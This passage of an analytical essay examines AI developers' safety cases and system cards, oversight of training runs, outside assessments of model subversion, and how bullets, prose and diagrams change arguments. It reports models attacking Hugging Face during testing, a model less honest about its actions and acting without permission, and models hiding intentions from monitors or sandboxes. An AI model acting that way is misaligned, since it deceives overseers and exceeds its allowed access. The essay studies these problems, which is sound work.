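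Inferring from similar test results that two models pose similar risk assumes that they will be used similarly, which is easy to miss. If Opus 5 were as safe as Fable 5 on each task but people gave it ten times as many tasks, the expected number of incidents would be ten times higher. Wider access to a company's internal systems could also raise the risk without any change in the model.

The July card's argument for Opus 5 also depends on a judgement about a different model, Fable 5. Anthropic raised its general rating of misalignment risk in August, so anyone relying on the card has to check whether that judgement still holds. If it doesn't, the argument loses its support even though Opus 5 hasn't changed.

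### When comparison runs out

Comparisons with earlier models can be strong arguments. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated research. Its reason was that Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on every automated evaluation. This reasoning implies that Mythos 5 was also below the threshold. If it was, and if the evaluations cover the abilities that matter for research, the conclusion about Sonnet 5 follows. A lower average score alone would have been weaker evidence, because Sonnet 5 could still have been better at some important task.

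Anthropic couldn't make the same argument for Opus 5, whose research abilities it called "comparable" to those of Mythos 5. A comparable model could be slightly better, which might be enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic instead argued directly that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and had not sped up research enough to cross the threshold.

The summary uses these judgements where the argument for Sonnet 5 uses a test score. They aren't necessarily worse evidence, because Anthropic's researchers work with the models and may have a better idea of how much of their job a model can do than any benchmark could give. But outsiders can't check that impression unless the company also publishes evidence for it, such as how long similar projects took with and without the model.

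A developer that keeps finding its models "comparable" to the previous one can also gradually pass a limit. Suppose the limit is research at twice the pace it would have without AI, and each new model raises the pace by 10%. Each increase is small, but after eight models the pace is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times the original. Comparing every model with the same baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

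A developer can't compare its most capable model with a stronger one already judged safe. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. For Opus 5, it again reported CB-1 but not CB-2. A reader who saw only "CB-2 not crossed" in both cards wouldn't know that Anthropic had found the June decision unusually hard.

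A table of risk ratings alone could also hide an increase in risk that the company had reported. Anthropic, for example, rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

### Two routes to Critical for Astra

OpenAI's argument about Astra has a different structure, because a model counts as Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

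A developer needs to establish only one of these abilities to show that a model has reached Critical, but has to rule out both to show that it hasn't. A document arguing that a model is below the threshold therefore needs broader evidence than one arguing that it is above.

In August, OpenAI made neither argument. It only needed grounds to keep work on Astra paused until it had moved the work to stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports.

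OpenAI's September announcement, in which it rated Astra as Critical, can be rebuilt like this:

- The main claim is that Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI states this.
- The evidence includes Astra's successful attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. OpenAI states this too.
- The sub-claim between them is that Astra can do the same to many critical systems without human help. The two results suggest this but don't establish it.
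- The side-claim is that success against these two targets would carry over to others. This is a judgement about how similar the targets are.

A sceptic could accept both results and still object that two targets aren't "many". If that objection is right, the only consequence is that OpenAI put strong safeguards on a model that didn't need them. A developer that wrongly decides a model is below Critical leaves it without safeguards it does need, so it is reasonable to ask for a more complete argument before accepting that decision.

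### Accepting the conclusion, disputing the argument

A risk report has more room than a system card to explain why the developer reached its conclusion, but the two may be published at different times. Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February and added links to it in the model's *System Card* (2026) the same day. The card's list of corrections starts on 6 February, so readers had the card for at least four days without the longer argument about sabotage.

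Reviewers can agree with a developer's decision and still find the argument for it poor. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but wrote that the company's process for making such decisions "is breaking down" and wasn't on track to reliably get the one on Opus 5 right. METR's review of Anthropic's first risk report faulted the support for the conclusion on automated research, not the conclusion itself.

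A reviewer may have excellent reasons to believe that a model is below a threshold. Similar earlier models may have been below it, outside tests may point the same way, or the reviewer may know that the developer didn't make the model much larger. But if the report leaves these reasons out, other readers can't check them, and someone who has only the report should be less sure than the reviewer is.

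The gap also matters for later models. Suppose a report argues from test scores that a model can't automate research, but the reviewer believes it mainly because the model is only slightly larger than the last one. The next model is ten times larger but gets similar scores, because the tests had already stopped detecting improvements. The published argument still looks as strong as before, even though the reviewer's main reason no longer applies. If the developer had written that reason down, it would have known to re-examine the conclusion.

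OpenAI uses outsiders both to test models and to review its methods. Its account of external testing describes "methodology review" as an outside look at the frameworks and evidence that developers rely on to judge risk. Such a review can find that a developer has no good grounds for calling a model safe, even if no tester has shown the model to be dangerous. Reviewers should say separately whether they believe the conclusion and whether the developer's argument establishes it. If a company reports only that its reviewer "agreed", it may be leaving out the reviewer's judgment of the argument, which is the more useful of the two.

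### OpenAI's safety cases for training

During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, while trying to complete a task. The models had not been released, so an argument that they were safe to release would not have helped.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines don't cover use of the model inside or outside the company. Still, they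 partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases begin at release.

The safety case has to address three things:

- Alignment training should make the model less likely to learn bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents look for training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and they track whether the model recognises tests. The automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing.
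- Containment should keep the model inside its sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI uses its own strong models to look for ways out, and stores records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring should catch misbehaviour while it is happening. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes how the company reviews the safety case for a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then decide whether the run can go ahead, and any one of them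 can stop it. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is the closest these documents come to the prosecutor Barrett and colleagues wanted. A company can hold dissent reviews on schedule and still learn little from them if the reviewers are worried about their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three worked on safety at OpenAI, and Wang co-led its safety cases programme. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, and their letter doesn't establish how common that fear is.

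Readers outside the company get much less information. OpenAI says that after investigating a serious incident it should publish its findings, the review of what went wrong and the changes it made, but it mentions no duty to publish the safety case or the dissent report. The public would then see the argument only after it had failed, and perhaps not even then, because a post-mortem can describe an incident without including the claims people had relied on.

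By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. Once the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI also writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear when that review is compulsory.

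OpenAI's layers of protection back each other up only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. A model that hides its intentions could look well aligned in tests and get past monitors that read its reasoning, so both layers would fail together. OpenAI seems aware of this problem, because it measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines tell staff what to do, but a safety case also needs a side-claim explaining why doing all of it makes the risk acceptable. Without that explanation, a team could complete every item and still not know whether the run was safe. Mowshowitz also wants a model's attempt at misbehaviour to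 count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

The same article quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the decision to withhold another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and worse about pressing on with tasks without asking permission. An argument like the one for Opus 5 would fail for this model at the claim that it shows no new concerning properties. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't have to cross any capability threshold for OpenAI to decide against releasing it.

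### Apollo Research's four claims

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get access to internal material such as training data, monitoring systems and source code, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has the clearest task from a reader's point of view. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz recounts from the announcements, the claims are that:

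- training gave the models no incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't bring it out;
- models haven't attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- people would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs of it, a clean record in tests and in daily use is weak evidence, because investigators would have seen the same record whether or not it had done so. The findings from tests and from daily use therefore both depend on the side-claim that such planning would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability, so both findings should at least appear together with that side-claim.

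Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

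Suppose Apollo concludes that training didn't reward subversion, and OpenAI removes the evidence about coding tasks. Without an explanation, readers would see a general conclusion with some evidence and might not notice that any was missing. Apollo could add, "We have seen evidence about coding tasks that we can't publish. Readers can check our conclusion for other tasks but have to trust us on these."

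The rule helps less when OpenAI withholds information from Apollo. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can do this for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which staff the assessors may speak to. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, but readers won't learn about evidence that was withheld without Apollo's knowledge. Mother Jones may not be impartial, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz also concludes that the access falls well short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

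The other assessors have narrower tasks or publish less:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limit on what outside readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
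| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce will see safety case documents in its first assessment. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, using information on how test results affect release decisions. Outsiders currently know least about this step, since a published score doesn't show how much it influenced the decision. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

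Lack of time may limit assessors as much as lack of access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they described the agents' judgement as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Disclosing this was good practice because it helped readers judge how far to trust the findings.

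### What the law asks developers to justify

Legislators have begun to require some of these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' policies on catastrophic risk, notes that new laws increasingly hold companies to account by building such policies into reporting requirements.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the website TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and applies its strictest requirements to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In the European Union, a code of practice accompanies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

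OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of both, so its commitments show how one company interprets them. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has to document why it considers the risks acceptable and describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold".

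Under that last requirement, developers must name some of the defeaters in advance. For example, a justification might lapse if someone stole the model, or if new software made the model much better at finding security flaws. Someone at the company has to watch for those events, and a regulator who has the list can ask whether any of them has happened.

The framework deals with uncertainty mainly through safety margins and by treating test results as lower bounds. OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none of these commitments requires it to say how confident it is in those estimates. A developer could document a one-in-a-million risk, explain why that is acceptable and list the conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold, without saying whether it is 60% or 99% sure of the figure.

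OpenAI has no settled threshold for manipulation, such as the use of a model in election interference. It says that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but without a threshold the company can't justify a release by pointing to a score below it. It has to argue that it would notice the harm early enough to stop it. The cyber safety case relied on the same kind of argument for novel attacks, and each step from detection to shutdown needed its own evidence.

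## What bullet points, prose and diagrams do to an argument

A developer can argue in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a diagram that it would notice an attack early enough to stop it. All three can contain the same facts, but a list usually leaves out the words that connect them, so readers have to work out for themselves how the facts support the claim.

### What disappears between two bullets

Sentences connect claims with words such as "because", "so", "but", "only if" and "unless". Readers of "The model failed the test because the practice network was down" know to ignore the result. If the failure and the outage are in separate bullets, a hurried reader may take the failure as good news and the outage as a minor technical note.

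Suppose a system card supports the release of a model with two bullets:

- The model can't carry out a network intrusion (90% confidence).
- The company's monitoring would stop an intrusion in time (80% confidence).

Two bulleted claims look the same whether a release is safe only when both are true or when either is true. If the claims are independent and have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, an argument that needs both holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. An argument that needs only one fails only when both are false, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. A board that requires 95% should reject the first argument and accept the second.

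A careful reader might guess that either claim is enough, since nobody needs to stop an intrusion that the model can't carry out. But the first bullet may be about attacks by the model alone and the second about attacks by people using it, in which case the release needs both claims.

The missing "and" or "or" matters more here than the assumption of independence. Without that assumption, the 72% could be anything from 70% to 80% and the 98% anything from 90% to 100%, so the two ranges don't overlap.

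A third possibility is that one bullet is a reason for believing the other. If the second bullet were "the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities (80% confidence)", the authors might already have allowed for that doubt when they chose 90% for the first. Multiplying the two numbers would then count the same doubt twice.

### One argument in three forms

Here is a short invented safety argument in prose:

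> Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model can't break into a network by itself and our filter stops people from using it to break in. We think it can't break in by itself because it solved none of 20 intrusion tasks, though that result counts only if our testers brought out its full ability. We think the filter works because it blocked 97 of 100 harmful requests. The filter would be useless if somebody stole the model, since the thief could remove the filter.

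Somebody in a hurry might turn this into five bullets:

- No unacceptable cyber risk
- None of 20 intrusion tasks solved
- Thorough elicitation
- Filter blocked 97 of 100 harmful requests
- Model protected against theft

As a labelled tree, with indentation in place of boxes and arrows, it looks like this:

- C1, main claim: releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Needs both C2 and C3.
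  - C2: the model can't break into a network by itself. Needs both E1 and W1.
    - E1, evidence: the model solved none of 20 intrusion tasks.
    - W1, side-claim: the testers brought out its full ability.
  - C3: the filter stops people from using the model to break in. Needs both E2 and A1.
    - E2, evidence: the filter blocked 97 of 100 harmful requests.
    - A1, assumption: nobody has stolen the model.

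| What a reader may want to know | Prose | Five bullets | Labelled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the main claim need both the test and the filter? | Yes, from "because … and" | Unclear | Yes, from the label on C1 |
| What fails if the testers did a poor job? | The claim about the model acting alone | Unclear | C2, and therefore C1 |
| What fails if somebody steals the model? | The claim about the filter | Unclear | C3, and therefore C1 |
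| Why would theft matter? | A thief could remove the filter | Missing | Missing, unless the author adds a note |
| How sure are the authors? | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The worst change in the five bullets, and an easy one to overlook, is that they turn two conditions into reassuring claims. In the prose, the test counts only if the testers did well, and the filter is useless if somebody steals the model. The bullets list "thorough elicitation" and "model protected against theft", although nobody has supplied evidence for either.

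Prose has its own weakness, since a fluent sentence can use "because" to join two claims when one doesn't support the other. A reader of the paragraph can go from 97 blocked requests to a filter that "works" without noticing a gap. In the tree, a reviewer can see that nothing under C3 explains why blocking 97 out of 100 requests is enough to stop an attacker, who could reword a blocked request and try again.

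The labelled tree is a bulleted list, but it preserves the argument because every item has a label and every claim is followed by a note of what it depends on.

### Three goals, three plans

In a 1998 *Harvard Business Review* article on planning at the manufacturer 3M, Gordon Shaw, Robert Brown and Philip Bromiley argued that a list can show only three relations between its items: order in time, relative importance, or membership of the same set. It can show only one of these at a time. The statistician and information designer Edward Tufte quotes the article at length in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), which attacks the use of slides for serious analysis.

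Their example is a five-year plan with three goals: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30%, and introduce ten new products a year. The goals fit at least three different plans:

- Better marketing wins market share, which brings in profits, which pay for new products.
- New products bring in both market share and profits.
- An unexpected profit pays for advertising and new products, which win market share.

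If the new products fail, the company can still meet its other two goals under the first plan, but will probably miss all three under the second. Managers who had approved the same three bullets might not discover until then that they had been following different plans.

The safety argument has the same problem, since readers of its five bullets can't tell which claims would still hold if a test were faulty. However, Shaw and his co-authors were describing what they had seen in companies and didn't run an experiment. Managers may write bullets because they haven't decided how their company's goals fit together. Asking them for paragraphs would then reveal that they hadn't decided, but wouldn't by itself produce a better plan.

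### The Columbia slide

The best-known argument against bullet points is based on a slide about the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, foam insulation broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing 81 seconds after liftoff. While the crew was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared three quick reports for NASA on the possible damage, all as slides. NASA officials took them to mean that the shuttle was not in danger and didn't investigate further. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

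The key slide, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", concerned a computer model that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. "Conservatism" referred to the model, which had predicted more damage than had occurred in earlier tests, but an official could easily take the title as reassurance about the tiles.

The last lines of the slide undermined that reassurance. The tests had used pieces of about 3 cubic inches, while the engineers estimated that the piece from the fuel tank was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. A later analysis put the figure at about 400 times. A model that overestimates the damage from small fragments may not do so for a fragment hundreds of times larger.

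The size of the foam was an undercutting defeater, since the test results could be accurate and still not support the conclusion. The slide gave the test results and the size difference without connecting them. A version in sentences could have connected them with "but" and "so", and might have read: "In tests, the model predicted more damage than occurred. But the test pieces were hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing, so the tests don't show that the model overestimates damage in this case."

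Tufte counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences. The difference in size appeared at the very bottom, on one of the lower levels. He also found "significant" and "significantly" used five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to enough damage to kill everyone on board. He suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its report that August. The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. NASA had also given the Board slides when the Board expected technical reports, and the Board called this habit an example of the agency's "problematic methods of technical communication".

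### Whether PowerPoint was to blame

Tufte argues that the problem goes beyond one engineer's poor choice of title, because PowerPoint's standard templates push people towards short phrases, deep outlines and too little evidence. Farkas makes a milder argument in *How PowerPoint Adversely Mediates Thought and Possible Remedies*. He thinks that dividing material into separately titled slides makes it hard for presenters to show which points are subordinate to which, but that better design can largely solve the problem.

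Critics reply that Tufte blames a tool for its users' failings. In a discussion on Tufte's website, *New edition of “The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint”* (2003), the reader Athel Cornish-Bowden points out that people can make equally thin, bullet-filled slides with other programs. He also rarely sees such slides in the talks he attends, which suggests that PowerPoint doesn't force anyone to make them. These points defend PowerPoint well, but they don't defend bullets, since a list without connectives leaves out how its items are related in any program.

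Some of Tufte's own evidence also fits his theory badly. He complains that slides hold too little text, and found a median of 40 words on text-only slides in a large sample from the internet. But the Boeing reports had a median of 97 words per slide, and they included the most important fact. Its position and the missing connectives better explain why people missed it than a shortage of space does.

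Tufte notes that NASA engineers wrote several hundred emails about the possible danger, 90% of them in ordinary paragraphs, and takes this as proof that people could reason about the problem without bullets. The bigger difficulty is that the Board found that emails expressing deep concern never reached the managers in charge of the mission, so writing them in prose didn't help.

NASA also had problems that no change of format would have fixed. Managers turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, then expected them to show there was a danger without the pictures. The first damage briefing took 40 minutes, but senior managers spent three minutes on the subject at their meeting. Someone who had already decided that foam was harmless might have skimmed a well-written report just as quickly.

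The slide probably contributed to the misunderstanding, but we can't tell from this case how much, because nobody knows what the same officials would have decided after reading the same analysis in paragraphs. Tufte wrote in the online discussion that his essay was also about the failures of "the pitch culture", so he was criticising organisations as much as software.

NASA changed its advice. In 2004 Ralph Roe, the director of its new engineering and safety centre, said the biggest lesson of the centre's first four studies was to curb "PowerPoint engineering". He wanted engineers to go back to writing reports, because slides were a poor way to document results.

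### Experiments on connectives and slides

In experiments published in 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues had students read more or less coherent versions of science texts. The more coherent versions had added connectives, explanations and headings to make the connections between ideas explicit. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from these versions, but students who already knew a lot did better on questions that required real understanding after reading the less coherent ones, apparently because they had to supply the missing links themselves.

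These findings don't establish that experts would do well with a terse safety document. The experiments used established science, so a knowledgeable student who filled a gap would usually fill it correctly. A cyber expert can't tell from background knowledge whether a developer meant "and" or "or" between two claims, and may confidently fill the gap with the wrong one. The coherent texts also differed from the less coherent ones in several ways at once, so the results don't show the effect of connectives alone.

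The closest test of bullets on slides is a 2013 experiment by Garner and Alley. Engineering students watched a narrated talk with one of two sets of slides. Each slide in one set had a full-sentence headline above visual evidence, while each slide in the other had a short topic title and bullets. The students who saw the sentence headlines understood the material better. This supports Tufte's preference for sentences, but the two sets also used pictures differently, so the bullets may not have caused all of the difference in understanding.

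*Does a presentation's medium affect its message?* (Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn, 2017) reviewed the earlier research and found most of it weak. Of 28 comparisons of students' performance under PowerPoint and traditional teaching, 17 found no difference, nine favoured PowerPoint and two favoured traditional teaching. Students liked PowerPoint better in 21 of 26 comparisons. None of the 66 studies in the review assigned presenters to formats at random, and in 82% of them the researchers were studying their own teaching or students. Many of the benefits could therefore have come from an enthusiastic lecturer with new slides.

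Their own experiments were much more careful. They randomly assigned 146 people to give a short business pitch with PowerPoint, with Prezi (a program that zooms around one large canvas) or with no visual aids. Each presenter had 45 minutes to prepare and then spoke live to a small online audience. On a five-point scale, audiences rated Prezi talks about half a point higher than the others for qualities such as organisation and persuasiveness. They rated PowerPoint talks no differently from talks without visual aids.

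In a second experiment, 1,069 people played company executives who had to decide whether to accept a business offer. Each watched one recorded pitch, or an unrelated video:

| What participants watched | Share who accepted the offer |
|---|---|
| Prezi pitch | 53.7% |
| PowerPoint pitch | 49.8% |
| Spoken pitch without visual aids | 45.5% |
| Unrelated video | 37.5% |

The result for PowerPoint was 4.3 percentage points higher than for speech alone, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +13, so PowerPoint might have helped a fair amount or hurt slightly. The format made no detectable difference to what participants remembered or understood, but Moulton and colleagues are cautious about this result because they designed the talks to persuade rather than to teach.

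These experiments don't settle the debate about bullets, because the presenters designed their own slides, which could contain full paragraphs or diagrams. The experiments also didn't test which audiences would notice a flaw planted in a pitch, though finding flaws is a board's most important task when it reviews a safety argument.

An older experiment that Moulton and colleagues describe suggests that people can judge a presentation by its polish instead of its content. Guadagno and colleagues gave undergraduates the same statistics about a football recruit as a written summary, printed slides or animated slides on a computer. Those who saw the animated slides tended to think more highly of the recruit, and there was some evidence that the effect was stronger among people who knew little about football. The experiment used only one presentation, so it isn't strong evidence, but a developer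 presenting to a board without technical training should be wary of the same effect.

Most of this research also concerns slides presented by a speaker, who can point to a bare bullet and add "but those tests used much smaller pieces", and whose audience can ask questions. Somebody reading a system card alone gets neither the added explanation nor the chance to ask. The Columbia slides were also read without a speaker once people at NASA began to email them to each other. But readers can go back and check a sentence, which listeners can't do. The effects of format may therefore be larger or smaller in documents than in talks.

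### Experiments on argument diagrams

Safety engineers adopted diagrams partly because they found long prose arguments hard to follow. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) gives the usual reasons: prose can be vague and badly organised, repeated cross-references interrupt the main argument, and people on the same project may understand the text differently. The paper lists better comprehension as the main benefit companies have found in Goal Structuring Notation.

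Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used narrative reports. Many thought that notation helped them and their colleagues organise information, but four had complaints. One found that the extra types of box distracted from the argument itself: "Arguments are about premises and reasonings." People who have spent years learning a notation may also forget how it looks to a newcomer.

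Experiments give the diagrams some support. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) had psychology students study an argument either as text or as an argument map, in which boxes hold the claims and lines show what supports or opposes them. The students with maps remembered more of the argument, but the maps didn't clearly improve comprehension. Remembering the claims is useful to a board, but its main task is to work out whether they justify the decision.

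*On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023) reports that argumentation graphs had a positive effect overall on how 25 participants interpreted texts. The graphs seemed to encourage more critical reading, especially on unfamiliar topics. That would be useful for AI safety cases, which are unfamiliar to most people, but the sample is small.

In *Text vs graphs in argument analysis*, 20 people used both text editors and graph editors to analyse political debates, and each type of tool had advantages and drawbacks. The paper notes that an argument can branch in ways that are hard to convey in linear text, but that there is little empirical evidence that graphs are better.

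Research on learning is somewhat more favourable to diagrams. Moulton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Nesbit and Adesope, which found that students learned more from concept maps than from texts, lists or outlines. A concept map shows how ideas are related, not whether a conclusion follows, so the finding may not carry over to safety arguments. In an experiment from the same review, students watched an online lecture with concept maps in Prezi or without them in PowerPoint. They preferred the maps but learned no more from them.

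The most direct challenge to diagrams comes from a computer security paper, *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, which compares tables with graphical models of the risks to a system. The researchers asked participants questions about the risks and measured how many of their answers were correct and how many of the correct answers they found. Participants did better with tables on simple questions, and in some cases on complex ones.

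That result makes sense for simple questions. To find out which safeguard deals with a given threat, a reader can go straight to the right row of a table, but in a diagram they have to find the right box and follow its arrows. One reviewer of the research reasonably asked whether the tasks had happened to suit tables. A tree might be better for tracing what else fails when one piece of evidence is wrong, because a table shows one layer of support clearly but becomes awkward with five.

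Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers communicate confidence to executives visually rather than in text wherever possible, because executives may have little technical background. The experiments don't support a general preference for visuals. A picture may help executives remember the argument, but a table may be better for looking something up. A diagram full of unfamiliar symbols could impress executives without helping them find the argument's weakest step.

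No experiment appears to have tested these formats on AI safety documents, or to have compared how many flaws reviewers find in the same safety case presented as prose and as a diagram. Claims that a tree would help a board understand a system card, or that bullets would mislead the board, are therefore inferences from studies of students, business pitches and security models. No experiment is needed to show that the words "both of these are necessary" determine whether 72% or 98% is the right figure, but how often readers guess wrong without them is unknown.

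### Where a list is the better choice

Lists are useful when the items don't depend on one another. A reader who wants to know which languages a developer tested, or which models a risk report covers, can find the answer faster in a list than in a paragraph. Even Tufte grants that lists can help very disorganised speakers organise themselves.

Lists also suit conditions that must all be met. Before starting a training run, a team might have to confirm that the sandbox works, that someone is watching the alerts and that the automatic pause has passed its test. Anyone can see at once if an item is missing from the list or unticked, whereas a reader might overlook the third condition in the middle of a long paragraph.

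Parallel items are easier to compare in a list. For example, three bullets would make the deadlines in the seven-day shutdown argument easy to see and add up. The condition that there are no delays between the activities belongs in a sentence before or after the list.

Bullet points don't show how the claims in a list relate to each other, but an introductory sentence often can, such as "The release is safe only if all three of these claims are true" or "Any one of these safeguards would be enough." If no such sentence fits, because the first item supports the second and the third is an exception to both, a paragraph or a tree diagram is better than a list.

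### A caveat two bullets away

Even careful authors can separate a result from its limits, as Barrett and colleagues do in the executive summary of their paper. In one bullet, they state that each of the seven components of the shutdown argument would need 99.3% confidence. In the next, they suggest that developers would find this very hard to achieve. They wait until the third bullet to caution that the result applies to an argument in which every claim has to be true and the claims are independent.

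That caveat makes a large difference. If all seven components always held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% overall. If the developer instead had two independent lines of argument, each sufficient to establish the claim, each would need only about 78% confidence. Someone who copies only the first bullet into a presentation could easily leave the audience thinking that every safety case needs 99.3% confidence in every part.

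Anyone who reads Barrett and colleagues' whole list will find the caveat, but people quote and copy bullets one at a time, so each bullet needs to state its own conditions. This one could read, "If all seven components must be true and the doubts about them are independent, 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each."

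## What is lost when a safety report is shortened

A result from a long study usually passes through several shorter texts before it reaches a decision-maker. The researchers condense it into an abstract, their organisation announces it, journalists report it, and a developer may then cite it in one line of a system card. At each step, somebody decides which conditions, comparisons and ranges to leave out.

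### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The LLMs ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

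The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Too few people finished for the trial to show much about this outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%).

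A Bayesian model that wasn't part of the original plan pools the results of all five tasks. It estimates that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all.

### "No significant uplift" and "1.4 times uplift"

One system card could truthfully say that a trial found "no significant uplift", and another that the same trial estimated "1.4 times uplift". A reader of both would probably think one was wrong.

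"No significant uplift" describes the main outcome, and means that chance could easily have produced the difference between the groups even if LLMs had no effect. LLMs may still have had an effect, since the interval runs from a 76% fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise, and two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. A board that concludes "LLMs don't help novices" has mistaken a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there isn't one.

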